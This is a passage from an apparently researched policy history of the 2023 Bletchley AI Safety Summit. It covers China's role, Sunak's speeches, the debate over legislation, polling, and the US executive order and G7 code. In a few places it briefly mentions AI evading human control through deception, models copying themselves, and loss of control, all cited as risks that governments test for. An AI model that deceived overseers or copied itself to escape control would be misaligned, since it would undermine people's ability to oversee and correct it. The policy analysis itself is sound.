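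American policy did differ from Britain's approach. Trager said Washington preferred to keep advanced AI among its allies, restrict exports to rivals and coordinate through small groups such as the G7. Drexel went further and said the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI. Even so, the Biden administration took part in the meeting, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, shared a stage with Wu at the opening session. Any objections the other G7 governments had did not stop them from also attending and agreeing the Declaration alongside China.

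### China's part in each session

The National (2023) reported that China was expected to send Wu with representatives of its foreign ministry, companies and academia. The table shows where China took part, according to Clifford's evidence to MPs and the press reports.

| Date | Session | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November | Opening session | Wu spoke |
| 1 November | Roundtables on risks and responses | Chinese delegates took part, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one |
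| 2 November | Ministers' discussions, chaired by Donelan | Wu took part, and China backed the science report |
| 2 November | Sunak's session on testing | Not invited |

Donelan also met Wu separately on the second day.

Press coverage of the events of 2 November was confusing. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported on 3 November that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the day before, although Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and Wu was missing from the official photograph. It also said that the Chinese technology ministry would not explain why China "did not agree" to the proposal on testing models. Readers could easily conclude that China had attended the testing session and rejected the proposal.

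Clifford told MPs that there had been "no disagreement". Wu attended Donelan's meeting that day, while the testing agreement came out of Sunak's separate meeting. Clifford had reason to play down any quarrel, but earlier statements and reports support him. Forrest and Devlin wrote on 26 October that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to the second day's talks among like-minded countries, and Dowden said on the first day that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. China was therefore absent from the testing statement because Britain had never asked it to join, not because it refused.

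The British government could have prevented the confusion by explaining why China was missing from Sunak's session, but it declined to do so. A spokesperson would not discuss which countries had taken part in what, and Sunak did not answer directly when a journalist asked why he had excluded China from the final day. The Chinese ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British government.

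Wu had called for a "testing and assessment" system in his speech the day before, so he did not oppose testing in principle. Clifford thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime as the West, but he hoped the standards might converge. Bell pointed out that the commercial separation between Chinese and Western AI could change. It has since changed, and the AI Security Institute now tests Chinese models that anyone in Britain can download.

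### What the invitation achieved

Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* on 2 November that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said Britain could never reach an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". China's agreement proved the second group wrong but did not refute the first, because Truss had predicted that Beijing would break its word, not that it would refuse to agree.

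By the end of the summit China had joined the Declaration and promised, like the other countries, to nominate an expert for the science report. Clifford thought the invitation had also strengthened informal contacts between academics and companies, and created relationships that would not otherwise have existed. But Britain had given China a public platform, and the government faced some criticism at home. The Institute for Government judged that Sunak had "ridden out" the controversy. It also said it looked odd for a prime minister to seek Elon Musk's approval of the decision. Musk did approve, calling Chinese involvement "essential".

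Wu used the platform to state China's interests. He defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China and which some Western governments had begun to question. He also said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the American chip controls. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation wanted developing countries to have more say in governing the technology. China had launched its own governance initiative two weeks before the summit, so it came to Bletchley with an alternative to offer rather than accepting a Western programme.

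Clifford later valued the agreement mainly because he thought the chance to get it had been brief, lasting only while American chip controls seemed to be holding China back. Within a few months, he said, Huawei's AI chips looked closer to American ones than people had expected. Drexel described a less comfortable version of the same logic, saying that if Chinese leaders thought they could not keep up, they might push for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down. The GovAI workshop had also called the opportunity fleeting, but its reason was that Chinese policy was still taking shape.

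The chip controls could just as easily have led China to stay away, as Chatham House had feared, so Clifford's explanation is plausible but unproven. In July 2026 the UN brought all 193 member states together in Geneva to discuss governing AI, according to Brookings (2026), so Bletchley was not the last chance to include China in such talks, although some at the workshop had feared it might be. But Brookings found that the AI summits held that summer revealed a widening divide between the United States and China.

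Inviting China was the right decision. In October 2024 the Carnegie Endowment also called the choice "politically challenging but ultimately correct". The invitation had few downsides for Britain and led to a modest agreement that a summit of allies could not have produced. But China did not agree to any checks on its developers at Bletchley, and Britain had not asked it to.

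## The prime minister's public case about AI catastrophe

Sunak made his fullest public argument about the dangers of AI on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened, at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. His officials had just released their discussion paper on frontier AI. Sunak told the audience that the "easy speech" would have been about the technology's opportunities, but that the responsible one had to deal with people's fears. His argument went roughly like this:

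1. AI could help terrorists and criminals, for example by making it easier to build chemical or biological weapons.
2. In the most extreme and unlikely cases, people could lose control of AI completely.
3. Experts disagree about losing control, and some think it will never happen.
4. It would be so serious if it did happen that governments must prepare for it anyway.
5. Nobody yet understands the technology well enough to write sensible laws for it.
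6. Governments should therefore learn to test AI and work together on it, but should not rush to regulate.

Sunak mentioned weapons and terrorism before cyberattacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse. His officials had ordered the risks almost the opposite way, since they were confident that AI would worsen cyberattacks and much less sure about biological risks. He said only that each "could" happen, so his listeners could not tell which was most likely.

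Sunak fairly described the disagreement among experts over loss of control of AI. He called such a loss unlikely, which was slightly more definite than his officials, who had recorded the disagreement without settling it.

Preparing anyway made sense for the same reason that buying insurance does. A small chance of an enormous loss can justify some spending, and £100 million over two years was a small sum for a government. But the same argument applies to many frightening possibilities, so Sunak also needed a reason to take this one seriously. He pointed out that many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning about it. Their warning carried weight, though they also had a commercial interest in AI.

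### Warning and reassurance in the same speech

Sunak quoted the extinction statement of 30 May in full, including the word "extinction", which the government had left out of its press release announcing the summit. He immediately added that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over the risk "right now" and that he did not want to be alarmist. He used the phrase "peace of mind" three times. The last third of the speech covered AI's possible benefits, including nuclear fusion, better harvests and treatments for dementia.

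Sunak had good reason to reassure people when he raised the possibility of human extinction, but his reassurance went further than his policy. He promised the British people "the most advanced protections for AI of any country in the world", and the main protection he announced was the AI Safety Institute. The institute's testing would protect people only if somebody acted on a bad result, and ministers had left that decision to the companies.

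Journalists found both warning and reassurance in the speech. *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), a Press Association story published by LBC, began with the risk of extinction. Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023), in the Spectator, suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the prime minister. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with his advice not to lose sleep, but reported experts' complaints that he still focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on harms AI was already causing.

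### How his wording changed from June to November

Sunak had tried to reassure people from the start. Soon after the extinction statement came out, he said he wanted the public to know that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (quoted in YouGov, 2023). At London Tech Week on 12 June, he devoted one sentence to the dangers and did not mention weapons, loss of control or extinction.

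Sunak spoke about AI risk several times on 2 November, the summit's second day. His remarks on arrival and at the closing press conference appear in LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), and the government published the text of his closing speech.

| Date (2023) | Occasion | The danger | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | London Tech Week | "the most extreme risks of all" | Make Britain the home of global AI safety regulation |
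| 26 October | Royal Society | Terrorist weapons, complete loss of control, extinction | Test models, with no rush to regulate |
| 2 November | Arrival at Bletchley | A possible risk "on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war" | Leaders have "a responsibility to act" |
| 2 November | Closing speech | "losing control of AI completely" | Test models by agreement with companies |
| 2 November | Press conference | Technology developing faster than governments can follow | Binding requirements "will likely be necessary" in the end |

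Sunak's warnings had grown stronger by the time he arrived at Bletchley on 2 November. At the Royal Society he had quoted other people's comparison of AI's risks with pandemics and nuclear war. Now he said in his own words that there was "a case to believe" the comparison, though nobody could be certain. The same day Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told Times Radio that a "Terminator scenario", in which machines take over the world, was one possible outcome of AI after several earlier stages. When reporters later asked Sunak about her remark, he did not distance himself from it.

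The closing speech was milder. Sunak still mentioned losing control, but not extinction, pandemics or nuclear war. He said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity" and showed that leaders had "the political will and the capability to control this technology". The second claim had the least support of anything he said in these speeches, because his own officials had described serious gaps in knowledge of how to control advanced AI, and the summit had produced a voluntary agreement on testing. LBC also reported Elon Musk's view that it was "not clear" whether people could control something far more intelligent than themselves.

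The change of tone is weak evidence that Sunak had changed his mind about the danger, because any host wants to end a summit by announcing success. His position on regulation changed more substantially. On 26 October he had called his reluctance to regulate "a point of principle". A week later he accepted that binding rules would probably come, so he and his critics now disagreed mainly about when to introduce them.

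### From grave risk to no new law

Sunak gave two reasons at the Royal Society for not legislating yet. His government would always lean towards encouraging innovation, and nobody could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". At the press conference he added that legislation was too slow. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics quotes him saying that even AI's developers "are constantly surprised by what it can do", so regulation had to wait for scientific evidence. According to LBC, he also said companies had so far given the government the cooperation it needed.

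Sunak said that governments must act on catastrophic risk even though nobody knew how likely it was, but he also used the lack of knowledge as a reason not to pass a law. The two positions are compatible if research is the best first step. Waiting for its results before legislating makes sense if they will come soon, little is likely to go wrong in the meantime, and Parliament can legislate promptly afterwards. In autumn 2023 the last two conditions were doubtful. Clifford expected much more powerful models in 2024, and MPs thought that if they missed the coming session, they probably could not pass a significant law until 2025.

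Lack of knowledge was also a weaker objection to a law making companies tell the government what they were training and give its testers access. Such a law would have required much less knowledge than one specifying what makes a model safe, which nobody knew enough to write, and it would have helped officials get the knowledge Sunak said was missing.

The opposition Labour Party proposed something close to this. According to AJ Bell's *UK Labour party vows to force firms developing AI to meet requirements*, its plan would have required companies to report to the government before training models above a certain capability level, and to carry out safety tests with independent oversight. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, said it was "not good enough" for Sunak to warn of threats to national security and then refuse to hurry, Forrest (2023) reported in *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk*.

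Sunak had a reasonable practical reply. Capability is hard to use as a legal threshold when developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do. The government could have used computing power instead, as its white paper had suggested, but this is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Voluntary access was also available immediately, though relying on it required companies to keep cooperating, which was in doubt by September 2026. Sunak therefore had a strong case against legislating early on technical safety standards, but a weak one against requiring companies to report and give access.

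### The bill MPs wanted in the King's Speech

On 31 August 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published an interim report called *The governance of artificial intelligence*. It set out twelve challenges for AI policy, including the possibility that AI threatens human life. The MPs asked for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech, the monarch's annual announcement of the government's planned laws. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes the MPs' argument that this "would help, not hinder" Sunak's international ambitions.

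Their bill would have required existing regulators to take account of the white paper's five principles, and updated those regulators' powers. Sunak's point about not understanding the technology hardly applies to it, because ministers had written the principles themselves and had said in March that they expected to give regulators this duty later.

The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, called this disappointing in a statement WiredGov published as *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023). He warned that by 2025 it might be too late for Britain's approach to become the international standard, because the EU and the United States were moving ahead with their own.

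The next day Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member of the committee, asked Emran Mian why the government thought a bill was unnecessary. Mian cited the lack of evidence that regulators needed new powers, rather than Sunak's argument that nobody understood the technology well enough to legislate.

Clark replied that it would be a remarkable coincidence if AI had changed so fast and no regulator's powers needed adjusting. Mian pointed to the new online safety law and to bills on digital markets and data protection, and said the judgement about legislating further was "really finely balanced". But Clark noted that two of those measures gave regulators new powers, which supported his argument that other regulators' powers might need updating too.

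Clifford made a better case for the government. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AI mostly changes the scale of a problem, not its kind. A regulator that can act against a faked photograph can act against one made with AI, although it may need more staff and skills to handle the volume. Clark replied that it was "worth checking that rather than assuming it".

Clifford made one exception to his argument, general-purpose AI, where he said the new institute could make a "unique contribution". This was the technology Sunak had warned the public about, and the institute had no legal powers over it. So the two men had defended the absence of a bill without explaining why nobody in government needed new powers over the most dangerous models. Crouch told Mian that she found the possible harms "quite frightening" and that his answers did not give her much confidence.

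The next government accepted the MPs' conclusion, at least in principle. In January 2025 it agreed that Britain needed AI legislation and promised to consult soon on binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

### The conversation with Elon Musk

On the evening of 2 November, Sunak interviewed Musk in front of business leaders at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. Musk owned the social network X and had recently founded the AI company xAI, one of the nine developers at Sunak's testing session. Musk had posted a cartoon on the summit just as Sunak began his closing remarks at Bletchley. In it, world leaders declare AI a potentially catastrophic risk and add that they "cannot wait to develop it first".

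Musk was much friendlier in person. He thanked Sunak for the summit and said it would "go down in history as being very important", according to Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*.

Sunak spoke about the danger more cautiously than he had on his arrival at the summit. In a video extract on Dailymotion, he called it "not a definite risk, but a potential risk", and said his job was to protect the country by having models tested before release. Musk thought AI would most likely be a force for good, but he compared it to a "magic genie" that grants every wish and said such stories usually end badly (Euronews, 2023). He also wanted humanoid robots to have an off switch that nobody could disable over the internet.

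Musk said he disagreed with less than 1% of the rules his car, rocket and satellite businesses had to follow. Some people in Silicon Valley feared that government oversight would crush innovation. Musk agreed that oversight would be annoying, but said that "having a referee is a good thing". This supported Sunak's plan for government testing, but it also gave his critics an argument, because a referee can enforce rules and the AI Safety Institute could not.

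The most awkward exchange came when Sunak asked about the labour market. Musk predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed", because AI would be able to do everything. He said people would work only for personal satisfaction and would live on a "universal high income". Sunak replied that work gives people meaning and purpose.

Forrest wrote that this embarrassed the prime minister, whose party was pressing him to get more people into jobs. It also contradicted his public message. A few hours earlier he had called AI a "copilot" that would help people work faster. His example was a civil servant who prepared about 11 sets of tribunal papers a week and could now do the same work in an hour. In a separate comment piece, Data Center Dynamics asked why the department would not then cut its staff by a factor of thirty.

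Observers mainly criticised Sunak's manner. The same piece described him as "star-struck" and called the event a strange postscript to a serious summit. The New Statesman wrote that the air was "thick with embarrassment". Gray, in the Spectator's *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi*, found dramatic language but little that people had not heard many times that year. Several critics suspected that Sunak was thinking about his next job. He later defended the interview in Parliament after the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner said the world had "cringed" at it, according to The Independent's *Sunak defends Elon Musk interview*.

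The interview was embarrassing, though it did not make Sunak's warning less true. The more serious problem was that Sunak, after a week of arguing that governments must check AI companies' claims for themselves, admiringly hosted a man whose company his institute hoped to test. The jokes about killer robots from films also made it harder for the audience to take loss of control as seriously as he had asked a week earlier.

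### What the public thought

Three polling companies asked British people about AI and human extinction in 2023. YouGov did so around the time of the extinction statement, and Ipsos followed in September with *Public attitudes to AI* (2023). In October, Deltapoll polled nine countries for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. The Centre was part of DSIT, so the government was testing the extinction statement's wording on the public about two weeks before Sunak quoted it.

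| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Not stated in its article | Which of these are the most likely causes of human extinction? (choose up to three) | 17% chose robots or AI |
| Ipsos | 5,098 UK adults | How likely is AI to lead to the extinction of the human race? | 19% likely, 54% unlikely |
| Deltapoll | 1,090 UK adults | Should reducing the risk of extinction be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war? | 40% to 56% agreed, depending on the country |

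When YouGov asked what would cause human extinction if it happened, 17% of people named AI, up from 7% in February 2022, when the sample was 1,747 (YouGov, 2022). AI was still far behind nuclear war, at 55%, and climate change, at 38%. Not everyone who named AI was predicting extinction, and only about one person in ten expected it in their lifetime.

Deltapoll's result looks higher because people can want a risk reduced without thinking it likely. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) found a similar effect in the United States. When it asked people for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%.

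Ipsos asked the plainest question and drew its sample at random from household addresses, so its survey is the best guide to what people expected. Most respondents thought extinction was unlikely, as Sunak did. They were more worried about AI's effect on national security than about AI in general. For national security, 52% thought AI was more of a risk than an opportunity, compared with 32% for the economy.

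The public liked Sunak's testing policy but not his slow approach to regulation. In Deltapoll's survey, 76% of British respondents wanted independent experts to test powerful AI, and 62% supported a government-backed institute to do it. Such questions attract agreement easily, however, because few people would object to a safety test. Ipsos found that 60% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and only 13% thought it was doing the right amount. YouGov found that 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate the technology effectively.

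YouGov found that 52% of people thought first of AI's everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society, while 17% thought first of an apocalypse. Sunak's message was weakest on the everyday effects, as the evening with Musk had shown. The Institute for Government doubted that voters would take much notice of the summit.

More recent polls suggest widespread unease. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. This figure is not directly comparable with the 19% Ipsos reported earlier, because it is much easier to be concerned about a possible threat than to call extinction likely. In June 2026 the ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, found that 38% of adults thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13% thought the opposite, and 43% thought the two were equal. In 2023, Deltapoll's British respondents had also leaned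 towards seeing more risks than benefits.

Jobs were still a major worry in April 2026, when researchers surveyed 2,000 members of the public for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* that most people feared AI would destroy more jobs than it created, although they were somewhat less concerned about their own.

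## American, G7 and other initiatives in the same weeks

In the two weeks before the summit opened, China, the United Nations, the G7 and the United States all announced plans for governing AI. Most covered more subjects than the summit did. Only President Biden's executive order could compel companies to act.

| Date (2023) | Initiative | Legal force | Scope | Closest to the British agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
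| 18 October | China's Global AI Governance Initiative | None | AI in general, with equal weight on development and security | Testing AI according to its level of risk |
| 26 October | UN advisory body | None, advice only | Risks, opportunities and governance worldwide | A shared understanding of the risks |
| 30 October | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Voluntary | Developers of the most advanced AI | Testing before release |
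| 30 October | American executive order | Binds federal agencies and lets them place a reporting duty on some companies | Security, jobs, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI | Reports to the government on safety tests |
| 1 November | American AI Safety Institute | No regulatory powers | Standards, testing and guidance for regulators | Testing frontier models |

### China and the United Nations

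Xi Jinping announced the Chinese initiative in Beijing at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for countries in China's overseas investment programme, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the text China's foreign ministry published two days later, acknowledged "unpredictable risks" but called on countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security", whereas Bletchley's programme was mostly about risk. The British and Chinese governments were closer on testing, which Wu Zhaohui raised again at the summit.

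António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, launched his AI advisory body on the day Sunak spoke at the Royal Society. Verdict reported that its 39 members included company executives, officials and academics, and came from countries including Russia, which was not at Bletchley. Guterres had a different danger in mind from Sunak's, saying that "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", it was already clear that malicious use of AI could weaken trust in institutions and threaten democracy (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance*, 2023). At the launch, he also described watching an AI-made video of himself giving a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak (*Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*).

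The body's work on a shared understanding of risk overlapped with the first of Britain's five objectives, though Clifford thought the UN was too slow to rely on.

### The G7 code of conduct

As a G7 leader, Sunak endorsed the group's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It lists eleven actions for developers, including protecting model weights from theft, publishing reports on what their systems can and cannot do, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

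The first action is the closest to the British programme. Under this action, developers should test their systems throughout development, and particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. They should look for dangers including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, so the G7 document covers both the risks Britain chose for its summit and those it had left to other forums.

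The code is voluntary, and each country may apply it in its own way. The leaders promised to work with the OECD on tools to monitor whether companies followed it. They did not ask developers to let governments test unreleased models. The Bletchley testing statement added this three days later. The G7 (2023) leaders also wrote that they looked forward to Britain's summit.

### Biden's executive order

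On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order, which is an instruction to the federal government that needs no vote in Congress. The Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on the day the summit opened. Most of the instructions in its 36 pages are for government departments, on subjects from workers' rights to privacy, but one short part is about the companies that build the most powerful models.

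Biden's officials called these "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model needs broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a high level of skill at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such risks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
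- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

The first two are forms of misuse and the third is loss of control, the same dangers that British officials had chosen in September. Unlike the British definition of frontier AI, the American definition depends on whether a model is dangerous.

Nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the order used computing power as a substitute until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold covered some of the narrow biological tools that Britain had also included in its summit.

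Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for a general model, 10^26 operations, in 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips never work at their theoretical maximum. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly a fifth of the threshold, so the duty to report models was aimed at the next generation, which worried Clifford.

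### A duty to report and a promise to cooperate

The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, who held their models' weights and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Until the government wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any tests they had done related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events and models copying themselves.

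Britain had no equivalent. Its arrangement relied on the promises of June and the testing statement of 2 November.

| | American order | Testing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Legal requirement | Political promise |
| Who it covered | Any company developing a model above the threshold | Nine companies |
| What governments could get | The company's own test results and details of its security | A chance to test the model themselves, if the company agreed |
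| Timing | Continuous, including planned training | Before and after release |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

If an American company had trained a model above the threshold in 2024 and found that it gave useful advice on making a pathogen, the company would have had to tell the Department of Commerce, but it could legally have refused to give British officials access to the model.

The American duty bound companies more firmly than the British arrangement did, but it did not oblige them to run any particular test, so a company that had never checked for biological risks had nothing to report on them. A government that only reads companies' results is also limited by the gaps in their expertise that Clifford had described. British testers could look for what a company had missed, but only if it gave them access. Ideally a government would have both powers, but in November 2023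 neither the American nor the British government did.

Some descriptions made the order sound stricter or milder than it was. *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME report from Bletchley, said that companies had to share safety results before making them public. But the order's reporting clause requires information "on an ongoing basis" and sets no deadline before release. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told the summit that her department would "ask" developers to disclose their tests, although under the order she had to require it.

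### Kamala Harris at the American embassy

On the afternoon of 1 November, during the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke to about 250 guests at the American embassy in London. In her speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity. She then gave examples of people AI was already harming. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

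Harris said governments therefore had to deal with "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Both examples, like many of the cases in the civil society letter, could involve narrow software outside the summit's scope.

Harris was also tougher on the industry than Sunak had been at the Royal Society. She called American companies' voluntary commitments to the White House "an initial step", and said that without regulation and strong oversight some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing. She wanted Congress to legislate, but like Sunak, she had no AI law to offer, and the executive order went as far as the president could alone.

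The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) covers the announcements made with the speech. It lists 31 countries, including Britain, that had endorsed an American declaration on military AI, and ten foundations that had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. It also includes draft rules for the government's own use of AI. Federal agencies would have to assess the impact of systems that affected people's rights or safety, in fields such as housing, policing and health, and give people a way to appeal.

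The announced initiative closest to Sunak's plans was the American AI Safety Institute. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that writes technical standards. Like its British counterpart, it would test models for dangerous abilities, but it would also write technical guidance for regulators on labelling AI-generated content, preventing discrimination and protecting privacy, a task the British institute did not have.

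### Whether Washington upstaged London

Perrigo wrote that the American announcements "threatened to overshadow" Britain's claim to lead the world on AI safety. The timing supports him, since Biden signed the order two days before the summit opened and Harris announced the American institute a day before the British one was formally established. She made the announcement in central London, though she could have waited until she reached Bletchley the next morning.

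*Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) reproduces the background note that White House officials gave to journalists before Harris's speech. According to the note, Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and present American measures as a model for other countries. The note added that many people wanted governments to concentrate on catastrophic threats, and that Harris was "using her time in the United Kingdom" to argue for attention to present harms as well. It did not mention Sunak, whose summit was the best-known example of the approach she was criticising.

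The British and American governments were closer on the meaning of safety than Harris's speech suggested, because British officials had also defined it broadly in September. They disagreed with Harris about which harms an international meeting should focus on.

Not every American spoke as she did. At Bletchley that same day, Raimondo (2023) said in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* that the delegates were there to address "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI", which arise from misuse and from systems that might not operate as people intend. Her description matched the British agenda almost word for word. Raimondo welcomed Britain's institute before announcing an American one, and committed the two to a formal partnership.

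Her speech is important evidence of coordination because most of the other evidence comes from British officials, who had an interest in defending the summit. Clifford described daily contact with Washington as the summit approached. Mian said British officials had held "good conversations" with the Americans before the order, so it is very unlikely to have surprised them. The White House fact sheet partly supports these accounts, since it names the planned British institute as a partner for research and information-sharing.

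Sunak, as host, told Harris in Downing Street that evening that her speech had been "incredibly significant". James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, gave Perrigo a more direct answer the next day: "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing."

Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, thought a more optimistic country would have been quietly proud that its summit had acted as a "forcing function" for a superpower, pushing Washington to finish its policy by a fixed date. Cuéllar went further and credited the summit with spurring the American order, the G7 code and the UN panel. He was not a neutral judge, since his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment had worked with Britain on parts of the summit.

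Cuéllar's claim is too broad. The G7 began its Hiroshima process in May, before Sunak had announced anything. The American order built on commitments that companies had made to the White House in July, and it gave instructions to so many departments that it must have taken months to write. Martin's narrower point about the deadline is plausible, because the White House had an obvious reason to finish before Harris flew to London. Neither he nor Cuéllar quotes an American official confirming this.

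The White House wanted to work with Britain on testing and also wanted the credit for leading. Sunak lost some headlines as a result, but his policy suffered little, since most of the companies he was worried about were American and only the US government could require them to report anything. The new American institute also gave British testers a partner in the country where those companies worked.

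### Was Britain ahead or behind?

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had said that Britain could build an institute "a lot quicker" than the Americans because its Taskforce already existed. At Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November, the chair, Greg Clark, suggested to Mian that the opposite was true. Harris had said that her institute would guide regulators on discrimination and labelling, and Clark asked whether the British one would do the same.

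Mian said it was "slightly too early" for a definite answer. He suggested that the institute might one day study whether AI made the financial system less stable, and pass its findings to the regulators. Clark took this to mean that the Americans were acting while Britain was still thinking. He read out parts of the draft American rules, which would give every government agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. The rules covered uses of AI such as predicting reoffending, deciding asylum cases and screening tenants.

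Clark said Britain was very much behind. "No, I do not think that is our assessment," Mian replied. "On safety, we are moving very quickly." Clark asked whether bias in tenant screening was also a matter of safety, and Mian agreed that safety included present problems. Clark then asked where Britain's directions to regulators were, and Mian said the department was not certain it needed to issue any.

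Mian was right that Britain was ahead on testing, because it already had a working team, while the American institute was a week old and still mostly a plan. But America was ahead on rules for the everyday use of AI, as Clark argued, since Britain had a voluntary transparency standard that public bodies mostly ignored. Clark slightly overstated the American lead. The rules he read out were a draft for consultation and applied only to the government's own agencies, and the institute was going to offer regulators guidance they would not have to follow.

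Clifford questioned whether more rules meant better ones. He said critics could object that the order and the EU's planned law tried to anticipate everything that might go wrong, "right down to the two-person SME" (a small business). The objection fits the EU law better than the order's reporting duty, since no two-person firm could have afforded to train a model above the threshold.

That law, the AI Act, was still unfinished. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. By November 2023 the EU's governments and parliament were negotiating the final text. Clifford told the MPs that the negotiators had yet to settle "how, if at all, to regulate the most powerful general purpose models", which were the summit's subject. The Act would be binding on companies that sold AI in the EU, wherever they were based, so it was likely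 to go further than either the order or the testing statement. Negotiators reached a deal in December that included duties for the largest models.

### What became of the American measures

Raimondo and Donelan signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024 for the partnership Raimondo had promised. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she called the memorandum the culmination of her commitment at Bletchley. Ministers told MPs in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) that under the agreement the two institutes would develop a shared approach to testing models.

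Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order had given the Commerce Department until late January 2024 to impose the reporting duty, so American companies were subject to it for about a year. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to a later update to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023).

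In 2026 Trump issued his own order on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service finds some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but its oversight of frontier models is voluntary and does not require licensing or approval before release. This put the United States roughly where Britain had been in 2023. Britain's voluntary testing had lasted longer than the American legal duty, although it was also in doubt by September 2026. A law would have been harder for a new president to revoke or a company to ignore, but neither Congress nor Parliament had passed one when the summit met.

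## What the Bletchley Declaration says and how it was agreed

The United States, China and the G7 each published their own plans for AI in the two weeks before the summit. On 1 November they agreed on a single text, the Bletchley Declaration. It is about a thousand words long and creates no legal duties, so its value depends on which dangers the 28 governments jointly named and what they promised to do about them.

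### The text, part by part

The UK government published the declaration the same day. In it, the countries wrote that AI could "transform and enhance human wellbeing, peace and prosperity". They listed uses in health, education, food security, science, clean energy and climate, and linked them to human rights and the UN's development goals. They also wrote that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. They first mentioned risk in the third paragraph.

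The first risks the Bletchley Declaration names are everyday ones: bias, unfairness, loss of privacy, lack of transparency and deceptive content. It calls these issues "critically important" and affirms the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them, but the only action in that paragraph is to welcome the work of other international bodies.

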